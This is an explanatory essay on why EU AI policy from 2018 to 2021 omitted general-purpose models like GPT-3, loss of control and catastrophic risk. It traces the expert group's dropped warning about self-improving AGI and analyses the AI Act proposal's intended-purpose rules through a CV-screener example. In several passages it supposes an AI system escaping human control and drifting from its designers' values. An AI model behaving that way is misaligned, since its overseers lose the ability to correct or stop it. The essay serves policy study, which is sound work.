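# Why EU AI policy before 2022 left out general-purpose models and catastrophic risk

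## What had the EU published on AI by 2021, and what were general-purpose models?

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The 2021 proposal contained rules for particular uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on behalf of public authorities or controlling a safety function in a machine.

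Ten months earlier, in June 2020, the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that produces text and has no set purpose. It can translate a sentence, answer a quiz question or draft a news story, depending on what the user types. The 2021 proposal had no category for such a model. Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that the Commission made a system's legal treatment depend heavily on its intended purpose, although developers had been building systems without one for some years. The Council of the EU first added an article on general purpose AI systems in November 2021, in a compromise draft titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The Commission's proposal also contained almost nothing on loss of human control over AI or large-scale catastrophe.

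Three institutions make most EU law. The Commission, the Union's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, then amend the draft, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text. The European Commission's *Adopting EU law* describes a procedure of up to three readings, with a joint committee of the two bodies if the second reading fails. The AI Act took this route, and EU Monitor's legislative tracker, *COM(2021)206 EU* (2021), dates the final decision to 13 June 2024. Parliament and the Council can add anything they agree on, but they add it to a structure that Commission officials have chosen. By April 2021, those officials had been working towards a structure for the AI Act for three years.

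### The documents of 2018 to 2021

The main public steps were these:

- 25 April 2018: the European Commission, in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), announced a strategy of more investment, preparation for changes in work, and an ethical and legal framework.
- 18 December 2018: an expert group of 52 people, whom the Commission had appointed that June, put out the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for public comment.
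- 8 April 2019: after more than 500 comments, the group presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), with seven requirements that run from human oversight to accountability.
- 26 June 2019: the same group gave EU institutions and member states 33 recommendations on policy and investment, in the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.
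- 19 February 2020: the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a paper of policy options, and opened a public consultation on it.
- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposed the AI Act, with four levels of risk for "specific uses of AI", in the words of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021).

Only the last of these could become binding. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the guidelines were voluntary and meant for people who build, deploy or professionally use AI. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes that its members came from 28 countries and included computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists, companies and civil society organisations. Smuha also reports that they disagreed sharply over whether to mention artificial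 general intelligence.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal nevertheless traces the legal requirements for high-risk systems back to the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out in a pilot. The guidelines were therefore in part a first draft of the law, so a subject that had been dropped from them had lost one way into the proposal.

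The consultation on the White Paper closed on 14 June 2020, the month GPT-3 was released, so most of the 1,215 contributors probably knew little or nothing about the model when they wrote. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the internal body that checks the Commission's impact assessments, discussed the one for the AI Act on 16 December 2020 and rejected it. Commission officials revised it substantially, and the board approved the new version on 21 March 2021. The officials therefore had time to consider GPT-3, since work on the file was still going on nine months after its release, but we can't tell from these dates whether any of them did.

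### How a general-purpose model works

In its AI strategy of April 2018, the Commission described AI systems that each did one job. Its examples were systems that help Danish emergency services detect a cardiac arrest from the sound of a caller's voice, help Austrian radiologists find tumours by comparing X-rays with other medical data, and monitor farm animals and adjust their heating. The Commission said that an AI system, once it performs well, can help automate decisions "in the same domain" as its data.

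A tool that screens CVs is of this kind. A company collects old job applications, labels each with its outcome, and trains a program to predict the outcome from the text. The finished program can only score CVs. Its makers know before they start what it is for, whom it could hurt and roughly how. For instance, it might score women lower because the company used to hire mostly men. A legislator can write a rule for such a tool without much difficulty.

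A developer trains a general-purpose model without a particular job in mind, using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely next time. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the correct next token is already in it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. To predict that much text well, a model has to learn grammar, a great many facts, some arithmetic and a working sense of how a French sentence corresponds to an English one.

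A developer can then put the model to use in two ways. The older way is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on examples of a single task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, which changes its parameters. The result is a specialised version of the model, which can be quite similar to the CV screener.

Prompting does not change a model's parameters. The user describes the task in ordinary words, with or without examples, and the model continues the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, tested three versions. In the "zero-shot" version, the model received only an instruction, such as a request to translate English into French. The "one-shot" version added one worked example, and the "few-shot" version typically added 10 to 100, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens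 that GPT-3 could take in at once. With prompting, a user could put the model to a new use by writing a paragraph, without the dataset and further training that fine-tuning required.

The two kinds of product can look the same from the outside. A downstream developer, a firm that builds on another company's model, can instruct a general-purpose model to score job applications and sell the result as a CV screener without the model's provider knowing. If the screener marks women down, the cause may be the text the provider trained the model on, long before anyone considered using it for recruitment.

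### The models that officials could have known

Three language models from before the 2021 proposal show how quickly this changed. Their results don't indicate what AI can do now.

In 2018, researchers at Google presented BERT, whose larger version had around 300 million parameters. Developers fine-tuned BERT separately for each task, but no longer had to design a new architecture (the internal layout of a model) every time. Brown and colleagues credit this approach with substantial progress in reading comprehension, question answering and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). BERT could be adapted to many tasks, but each product built from it still had one use, so a law that regulated AI by use could have covered most of what people did with it.

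GPT-2, which OpenAI presented in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt tasks from a prompt alone, but it did most of them badly. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test. On CoQA, which tests answering questions within a conversation, it scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best systems of 2020. An official who saw GPT-2's scores in 2019 would have had little reason to build a law around prompting.

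GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored 85 on CoQA and 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where it matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up. It could do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words, and use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. It also wrote short news articles that people had difficulty telling from real ones. It did poorly on a hard test of textual entailment and on some reading comprehension, but nobody had trained it separately for any of these tasks. Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of examples in the prompt often grew with the size of the model, which gave some reason to expect larger models to do better. They also discussed possible harms, including misuse, bias and the energy used in training.

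In December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that "all current AI is still domain-specific" and needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely. That was a fair description at the time, when BERT had just been released. By the summer of 2020 it no longer held for text, because anyone could set GPT-3 a target by writing a sentence. The field still had no settled name for such models. Researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" in August 2021, four months after the Commission published its proposal.

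### Three omissions

The 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models, loss of control and catastrophic risk. These are separate subjects, and an explanation for one omission may not apply to the others. The novelty of GPT-3 might help to explain why the White Paper of February 2020 had nothing on models like it, but it cannot explain a lack of interest in the collapse of a power grid, which could happen without a new kind of model.

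General-purpose models can cause ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones. If GPT-3 ranks job applicants unfairly or produces insults about a religious group, it harms identifiable people without threatening society as a whole. The 2021 proposal left a gap in who had to address such harms. It set duties for providers of high-risk systems, but none specifically for the provider of a model that hundreds of other firms might turn into such systems.

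Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The system need not be general. A trading program that sells faster than its operators can intervene is temporarily out of their control, and the result may be no worse than an afternoon of losses for one bank. The High-Level Expert Group on AI came closest to describing a more serious loss of control in a footnote to its 2018 draft, about a future AI that builds ever more powerful successors to itself. The group wrote that such a system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully put them in. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did require human oversight of high-risk systems. That safeguard is meant for a known product with a person assigned to watch it, and it depends on that person still being able to overrule the system.

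Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. The cause may be a system that has escaped control, a system that does exactly what a malicious user wants, or an ordinary malfunction in a critical place. The European Commission's proposal partly covered such harm. It would have required providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which could well be a disaster for a whole country. But the same definition covered the death of one person, and the Commission set no higher category for the death of thousands. The proposal also excluded AI for exclusively military purposes, although the expert group had warned in its 2018 draft that autonomous weapons could lead to an uncontrollable arms race.

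## What happened to the expert group's warning about artificial general intelligence?

The footnote about an AI that builds its own successors belonged to section 5.5 of the expert group's December 2018 draft, "Potential longer-term concerns". It was the clearest warning about loss of control in any of the documents that led to the 2021 proposal, and four months later most of it was gone. Some participants blame industry for weakening the guidelines as a whole. The group's coordinator attributes the cut to a disagreement among experts that often had little to do with who employed them.

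The warning concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Smuha defines as a machine that could understand or learn any intellectual task a human being can. She adds that no such machine existed and that researchers disputed whether anyone could build one. A general-purpose model can be far less capable than that. GPT-3 would not have qualified as AGI, so the warning would not have covered models like it even if section 5.5 had been left unchanged.

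### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI put the warning in section 5.5, at the end of a list of "critical concerns". The earlier items were the identification of people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. At the top of the list, the members said they had not agreed on how far these subjects raised concerns, and they asked the public for comments. Only section 5.5 had a further notice, in which the group called the subject "highly controversial".

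The passage was one paragraph with four footnotes. The group wrote that longer-term concerns, beyond the AI of 2018, were "by their very nature speculative". It said their probability might seem very low but the harm could in some instances be very high, and it gave three examples.

Artificial consciousness would be AI with subjective experience. The members admitted that science had no widely accepted theory of consciousness, but pointed out that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had set out to build conscious AI anyway. If one succeeded, it might cause a great deal of suffering in machines, and people might have to give some of those machines rights.

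An artificial moral agent would reach its own judgments about right and wrong and act on them. No existing system could do this. The group worried that humans might no longer be responsible and accountable for what such a machine did, and that it could threaten people's self-determination.

The group's remaining example was an "unsupervised recursively self-improving" AGI, an AI that builds its own successors with no person checking each step. Its designers can put human values only into the first version. Every later version depends on what the previous one passed on, and the group saw no assurance that the goals would stay the same. The members said this concern did not apply to the AI of the time, including systems that improve their internal models as they gather experience.

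Self-improving AGI is the only one of these examples that is mainly about loss of control. The draft presented them all as examples of one kind of concern, which probably made self-improving AGI seem less credible. An engineer could take seriously the idea of a program that redesigns itself and still think of suffering machines as fiction.

The group then argued from risk assessment, which in its simplest form means multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. If an event has a one in ten thousand chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which most governments would think worth some effort to prevent. The draft gave no such figures. In a footnote on "black swans" (very rare events with a very large impact), the members wrote that scientific methods cannot compute their probability. They therefore asked for investment in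 research that would reduce the uncertainty, and for safety conditions on research into self-improving AI, but did not propose a ban or new duties for companies.

This argument persuades only people who accept that the event is possible. For someone certain that nobody can build AGI, the expected harm is zero, however large the harm would be. A sceptic could also object that the same reasoning would justify attention to every imaginable disaster, or that the guidelines were meant for people who build and use AI, who needed advice they could act on. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can do nothing about recursive self-improvement. But putting the probability at exactly zero takes a lot of confidence, and if it is merely very small, there is still a case for some research.

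### The text of April 2019

The public had six weeks to comment on the draft, and the group had asked for help with the question of AGI and artificial moral agents, which it could not settle itself. Smuha calls their inclusion the "most blatant example" of a topic on which the comments contradicted each other. Some commenters wanted these concerns included and others wanted them removed, and they also disagreed about how the group should describe them. According to Smuha, this merely mirrored the division among the group's members.

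The final guidelines still included a short passage on longer-term concerns, at the end of the discussion of critical concerns. In it, the expert group repeated that AI was domain-specific, kept the reference to unknown unknowns and black swans, and called for regular assessments of the subject because the impact could be high and developments were uncertain. *No red lines*, an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta that the organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English translation, incorrectly reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely" from the final guidelines.

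The examples had moved into a footnote. In the English original, the group wrote there that some people consider AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence or transformative AI possible examples of long-term concerns, although none currently exists, while many others consider them unrealistic. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans, and transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Klöver and Fanta give a version that had been translated into German and back, and its wording differs slightly. It begins "While some of us think", which places the disagreement inside the group. The original has only "some", so a reader could think the disagreement was among researchers in general.

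The list of possible examples had grown from three to five, but the final April text no longer explained how a self-improving system might drift away from its designers' values or why conscious machines might suffer. An official who read only that text would have learned that some people worried about AGI and that many others thought this unrealistic, but not what the worry was. The group had also weakened its request, from money for research in December to regular assessments in April, and it did not name anyone to carry them out.

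Human control in a more everyday sense remained prominent. In the draft, the group had argued that a more autonomous system needs more testing and stricter governance, and must keep behaving as intended when it receives less feedback. The European Commission's summary of the final guidelines mentions several arrangements for human oversight, from a person who can intervene in individual decisions to one who decides whether to use the system at all. The robustness requirement includes a fallback plan, and the societal well-being requirement extends to future generations. Developers could apply these measures to products on sale in 2019, but the measures were little help against the runaway process in section 5.5.

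### The case against industry

Thomas Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy in Mainz and one of the few ethicists in the group, probably wrote at least part of section 5.5. In an essay for the European Parliament, *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018), he had called artificial consciousness "highly problematic" because it might lead to artificial suffering, and the draft's footnote on consciousness is very similar. He therefore knew first-hand what happened to the passage, but he was not a neutral witness.

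Within about a day of the guidelines' release, Metzinger published *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion piece in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" and the best document on the subject in the world. Excerpts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* are harsher. In them he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and writes that they "ignore long-term risks" and "pretend to know things that nobody really knows". The last complaint would fit the footnote on AGI well, since nobody could know in 2019 that the concern was unrealistic, but he does not connect the two in these excerpts. "Ignore" is too strong, because the guidelines still asked for regular assessments.

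Metzinger's broader charge was "ethics washing", meaning that companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent binding law. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was not a member of the group, agreed with him in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Häggström had commented on the draft in January and later helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines towards the end of the group's work, but none of that text got into the final version. Häggström does not say which subjects it dealt with, so it is unclear whether it was an attempt to rescue section 5.5. He quotes Metzinger's verdict that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed.

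The group's membership gives the charge some support. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies, including Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Trade associations brought industry's total to 26, half the group. The group also had four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was a member, told the journalists that industry dominated the group too much. The software company SAP, for example, had an employee in the group and belonged to a trade association with a seat there. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, also sat on SAP's supervisory board.

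Klöver and Fanta describe in most detail the removal of the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up a list. After several workshops, the list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, the automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger said that numerous industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be cut, and it was removed. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, as the person responsible for the removal.

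Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the guidelines came out, she had called the result a breakthrough because it came from such a diverse group. This does not answer Pachl's accusation, which was about particular words. Metzinger's claim that the document no longer contained non-negotiable principles also needs some correction. The final text dropped the red lines as a list of forbidden uses, but a passage Smuha quotes from it calls certain fundamental rights absolute, gives human dignity as an example, and rules out weighing them against anything else. The group also wrote that if no acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not be developed or used in that form.

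### Two academics and the last meeting

In the same article, Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw from the group if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The article quotes neither of them and does not say who told the journalists about the threat. It also doesn't explain their reasons, beyond saying that the passage went too far for some members. Metzinger conceded to the journalists that the scenarios were very unlikely, but insisted that nobody should ignore them.

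Smuha's account fits this part of the article, though she names nobody. She writes that on the most controversial points, such as AGI, the dividing lines between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She also reports that no point caused as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents, and that the members argued about them until "the last hour of the last meeting" before they adopted the guidelines. By her list of dates, that meeting was on 18 and 19 March 2019.

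She also describes their disagreement more exactly. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The final document reflects this, with the general point in the main text and the examples in a footnote that records the dispute.

Smuha coordinated the group, so she had some reason to present its process as fair, although she wrote the article in her own name. Klöver and Fanta relied heavily on members who were unhappy with the outcome. These different sources agree that opposition to section 5.5 did not come only from industry, which makes the claim more believable. Some company representatives may well have been pleased to see the passage shrink, and Pachl said that industry members liked to play down the risks of AI in general. But none of these accounts describes an industry member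 demanding the removal of the warning about AGI. Metzinger and Pachl both say that industry members demanded the removal of the red lines, so blaming industry for the loss of section 5.5 confuses two separate disputes.

### Why consensus favoured removal

Under its rules of procedure, the group had to adopt documents by consensus and could vote only if it failed to reach one. Smuha sees this as a protection, because no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. Even in a vote, industry would have been one short of a simple majority, with 26 of 52 seats.

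The consensus rule also makes it hard to keep a disputed sentence. Suppose 20 members want a warning about AGI, 12 think it is nonsense and 20 have no strong view. The warning might well pass in a vote, but under consensus the 12 must either sign something they consider false or block the document. The warning's supporters can compromise more easily, because they can sign a text about bias and privacy without endorsing anything untrue, even if it leaves out what they consider most important.

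The supporters could also refuse to sign unless the warning stays, but they would be holding up some 40 pages that they mostly agree with over one paragraph about the distant future. A scientist's threat not to sign what he sees as science fiction is more believable, because his reputation is at stake. If Dignum and Floridi did threaten to leave, they were using the strongest form of pressure that such a procedure allows, and it would have worked almost as well for two people as for twenty.

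The group was also short of time. The Commission had given it nine months for the guidelines, with a second report due before the summer. According to Klöver and Fanta, the members had interrupted their discussion of legislation in November 2018 because they feared they would not finish the guidelines in time. With these deadlines, the group was unlikely to spend another month on AGI.

Every member had the right to withhold their signature and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, not even Metzinger. The group could also have kept the three examples and their explanations, and relied on the statement on the first page of the final guidelines that not every member necessarily agreed with every sentence. It had done much the same in December, when it published section 5.5 with a notice that members disagreed, but that was a draft for comment, which commits its signatories to less than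 a final text does.

A vote might not have saved the passage either. The footnote contrasts "some" who take the concern seriously with "many others" who do not, which suggests that the supporters were in the minority. But the wording was negotiated, and neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta report how many people were on each side.

### After the guidelines

The members could raise the subject again in the group's second report, the policy and investment recommendations of June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed about the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals on regulation, and Pachl expected the work to be difficult.

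The group's recommendations were firmer than the dispute in the spring had suggested. Shortly before publication, Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the experts had come out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens. The group, in which industry still held half the seats, had therefore restored much of Metzinger and Bergmann's list within three months. This counts against the idea that industry could keep out whatever it disliked, although recommendations to governments have little effect on companies until they become law.

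A similar comeback for AGI is harder to find. Smuha writes that the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in the guidelines. Read literally, this includes the longer-term concerns, which were on the same list. But the obligations she then mentions are traceability, auditability and oversight before a system comes into use, for AI that can significantly affect people's lives. These requirements apply to identifiable systems and look much more like the later AI Act than like section 5.5. Neither Smuha nor Agence Europe goes through all 33 recommendations, so their accounts could have left out a passing reference to long-term risk.

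The Commission published the White Paper in February 2020, before the group had finished its work. Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna who was also a member, complained about this in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article for Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that the Commission had not asked the group for any direct input or even sent its members a copy, and that the members learned of the White Paper from the press. They concluded that the ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

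If Metzinger and Coeckelbergh were right, a longer passage on AGI in the guidelines might have made little difference to the officials who wrote the White Paper. The two did not raise AGI again. They objected to the White Paper's silence on autonomous weapons and to the lack of money for training ethicists, and they praised its proposal to check AI systems before sale.

The two philosophers objected mainly to the plan to single out certain sectors and divide AI into high-risk and low-risk, which they thought far too coarse. They argued that risks change over time and that attractive applications "easily begin to drift" out of the area they were first assessed for. They wrote this in April 2020, about two months before OpenAI released GPT-3.

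## Why could a law built on intended use not reach a general-purpose model?

The White Paper proposed classifying an AI application as high-risk if both its sector and its intended use were risky. The 2021 proposal relied mainly on the provider's own description of the use. A company that sold a text model without naming a use would have had almost no duties, even if hundreds of firms built recruitment tools on it. Those firms would have had many duties, some of which would have required information that only the model's provider had.

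### How the rules depended on purpose

Article 3(12) of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, defines the central term, "intended purpose", as the use a provider has in mind for a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". An authority identifies this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Neither the system's capabilities nor how most customers use it affects its intended purpose under this definition.

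The Commission took the idea of regulating by intended use from product-safety law. Boine and Rolnick illustrate it with geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. The fabric may be much the same, but a tear can do more damage in a dam than under a road.

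The proposal classed a system as high-risk in two cases. Article 6(1) covered systems that the provider intended as a safety component of a product, or as a product itself, if EU law already required an outside body to check that product before sale. Typical examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices. Article 6(2) covered the uses listed in Annex III under eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Boine and Rolnick point out that the Commission defined the systems on this list by their intended purpose. Even the bans in Article 5 applied to particular practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and not to the underlying technology.

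Once a system counted as high-risk, its purpose also determined what the provider had to do. The European Commission laid down the general rule in Article 8(2) and repeated it in the detailed duties:

- Risk management (Article 9(2)): the provider had to assess the risks of using the system for its intended purpose, and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning departures from that purpose that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from contact with other systems.
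- Testing (Article 9(6) and 9(7)): the tests had to suit the purpose and did "not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". The provider had to choose the measures and thresholds in advance.
- Data (Article 10(3) and 10(4)): the training data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and had to fit the place and setting in which customers would use the system, as far as the purpose required.
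- Accuracy (Article 15(1)): the system had to reach a level of accuracy that was appropriate "in the light of" its purpose.

These duties suit a CV screener. Its maker can collect applications from the countries where it wants to sell, and can decide before testing how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable. Boine and Rolnick suggest that checking such a program for bias against protected groups might be enough. The same duties set no definite standard for a model without an intended purpose, because nobody can say which people the data should represent, or how accurate the model must be, before knowing whether it will grade exams or write poems.

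### A text model with no stated purpose

Suppose an American company sells access to a text model in 2021. Customers send text through an online interface, receive text back and pay by the amount. The company's website states that the model continues any text and leaves the rest to the customer. Suppose also that the proposal is already law. (In reality, it would have applied only two years after entering into force, and under Article 83 high-risk systems already on sale by then would have been exempt unless their design or purpose changed significantly.)

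The model is an AI system under Article 3(1). The European Commission's definition covered any software developed with certain techniques, including deep learning, that could generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans. The customer supplies an objective with every prompt, even if the company has set none beyond predicting the next token. The company's location doesn't matter, because Article 2 applied to anyone who placed a system on the EU market.

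The definition of AI therefore did not exclude text models. The European Commission wrote in the opening memorandum of *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) that it wanted the definition to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". Most respondents who commented on the definition in the consultation had asked for a narrow one. According to Boine and Rolnick, some companies pushed for a narrower definition so that their own products would escape the safety requirements.

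The model is almost certainly not high-risk. It is not a safety component, and the company has not said that it is for recruitment, credit scoring or any other use in Annex III. A model for every use could be read as a model for each use on the list, but the definition of intended purpose refers to a "specific context", which the company has not given. That reading would also require the company to test the model as a CV screener, a credit scorer, a lie detector and an assistant to judges, with data and thresholds for each, before selling it to someone who wants help with emails. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, similarly find that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any of the adopted law's risk categories, because no particular purpose ties it to a level of risk.

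This gave the company a reason to write as little as possible about what its model was for. Under Article 3(12), promotional statements count towards the intended purpose, so advertising that customers screen job applicants with the model might make it a high-risk system. Advice on using the model fairly in recruitment might do the same. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could describe its model vaguely, or forbid the uses in Annex III in its terms of service and not check closely whether customers complied.

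The remaining duties were slight. Article 52(1) required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it is to a customer who has bought one. Article 52(3) required users to label realistic fake images, audio and video, but not fake news articles of the kind GPT-3 could write. Under Article 69, the European Commission would have encouraged companies to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily, again based on the system's intended purpose. The company would not have had to test the model for harmful behaviour, document its training, enter it in a public database or report accidents.

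### A CV screener built on the model

Suppose a five-person firm in Ghent writes a prompt that tells the model to score job applications from 0 to 100 against a job advertisement. The firm adds a web page and sells the result to employers under its own name.

Annex III includes systems for screening or filtering applications, so this one is high-risk. The firm is its provider because it developed the system and put it on the market. Under Article 16, the firm needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the requirements), which Article 43(2) allows it to carry out itself. It must also register the system in an EU database, attach the CE marking (the maker's declaration that a product complies with EU law) and report any serious incident within 15 days. The employers who buy the screener count as "users" and must follow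 the firm's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

So the proposal did cover the screener, whatever technology it used. The adopted AI Act kept this part of the design, and the European Commission's guidance on the Act places systems that evaluate job candidates under point 4(a) of Annex III.

The firm's first difficulty is the training data. In Article 3(29), the European Commission defined training data as the data used to fit a system's parameters, including the weights of a neural network. The screener's parameters are the text model's parameters, so on a plain reading the firm is responsible for all the web text that the American company used. The firm has never seen that text, so it can't check it for bias as Article 10(2) requires. Even if it could, no collection of billions of web pages is complete and free of errors.

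A company that broke Article 10 could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. This was the highest band of fines, which also covered banned practices. For most other breaches, the maximum was €20 million or 4%. Authorities had to consider whether a small firm could survive the penalty, so the five-person firm in Ghent would probably have paid far less. Still, its greatest legal exposure was for data that somebody else had chosen. A court might have counted only the data that the firm itself had used, but then nobody would have been legally responsible for the web text.

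Testing is easier. Without any inside knowledge of the model, the firm can send it a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores for men and women. This may well reveal the discrimination the law was meant to prevent. Repairing the fault is much harder, because the firm can reword the prompt, correct the scores afterwards or give up the product, but it can't retrain the model.

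The American company might also replace the model behind the interface, and the firm's test results would then no longer apply to the model it was using. Article 43(4) required a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the American company had no duty to tell the firm about the change.

The Commission knew that firms built on models made by others. Annex IV, on technical documentation, required the provider of a high-risk system to describe any third-party pre-trained systems and how it had used or modified them. The firm could complete part of this description from the American company's website. It would have depended on what the company chose to publish about the model's architecture, the computing power used to develop it and the origin of its data.

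The officials came closest to solving this problem in recital 60. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain the law's aims but don't create duties by themselves. According to the text in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, suppliers of pre-trained models and data "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers to enable them to comply. No article required this. The firm in Ghent could have asked for a contract giving it the information, but a large company has little reason to negotiate with one of its smallest customers.

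Under Article 28, anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system replaced the original provider and took over its duties. For example, a clinic's supplier would become the provider if it took a program for detecting lung cancer and resold it for detecting heart disease. But the European Commission wrote this rule for systems that were already high-risk. The text model had never been high-risk, so giving it a risky purpose did not trigger the rule.

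An employer could also skip the firm and paste CVs directly into the American company's interface. The articles don't settle whether the employer would then count as having developed a high-risk system for its own use, with all the duties of a provider, or as having merely typed a question into a text model. On the more lenient interpretation, software would rank job applicants without anyone having to meet the requirements for such software.

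### A cyberattack with the same model

Suppose next that a criminal uses the interface to write thousands of personalized emails meant to trick employees of an electricity company into revealing their passwords. Gstrein and colleagues mention this kind of fraud, known as phishing, and ransomware attacks among the malicious uses of general-purpose AI. If the criminal gets into the control system and cuts off the power in winter, people may die.

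Criminal law forbids the attack, but the AI rules would hardly have applied to it. None of the bans in Article 5 covers it. Annex III did include AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission justified this entry in recital 34, reproduced by EU Monitor, by saying that a failure could put lives at risk "at large scale". This is the clearest reference to large-scale harm in the proposal, but it concerns safety components of systems such as the power grid, and a model that helps someone attack the grid from outside is not one of them.

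The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 would not have helped either, because they were meant to protect high-risk AI systems from attackers who tamper with the training data or feed the system deceptive inputs. In writing these rules, the Commission did not consider attacks carried out with an AI system.

Article 9 required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for high-risk systems. The concept would have suited text generators too, since a company that sells a fluent one can foresee that some people will write fraudulent emails with it. The Commission instead applied it to systems like the CV screener, where the likely misuse is an employer trusting the scores too much.

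The proposal had a similar gap on loss of control. In recital 48, the Commission wrote that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The Commission had evidently considered that a system might work against its own limits. But the American company would not have had to build these constraints into its text model, and the firm in Ghent could not have added them because it would have had no access to the model's inner workings.

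The exceptions were Articles 65 and 67, which applied to every AI system, high-risk or not. If a national authority had good reason to believe a system endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it had to investigate whether the system complied with the law. The text model would probably have passed, because so few of the rules applied to it. But under Article 67, the European Commission also required authorities to act against a system that complied but was still dangerous. The authority could order the company to remove the risk or take the model off the market, and the company then had to act throughout the EU.

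The proposal therefore gave authorities some power over general-purpose models. In theory, a regulator could have forced the American company to block phishing or stop selling. But the regulator would first have had to find the problem without test results, technical documents or incident reports from the company, which didn't have to provide any of them. It would most likely have acted after an attack. A recall at that point can prevent further fraudulent emails, but it is a poor safeguard against a disaster whose first occurrence is catastrophic.

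### Why the Commission could not simply update the list

The officials expected AI to change, and gave the Commission a way to extend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, without a new law. Under Article 7, the Commission could add uses by a delegated act, which would take effect unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months. The Commission also had to consider once a year whether the list needed changes.

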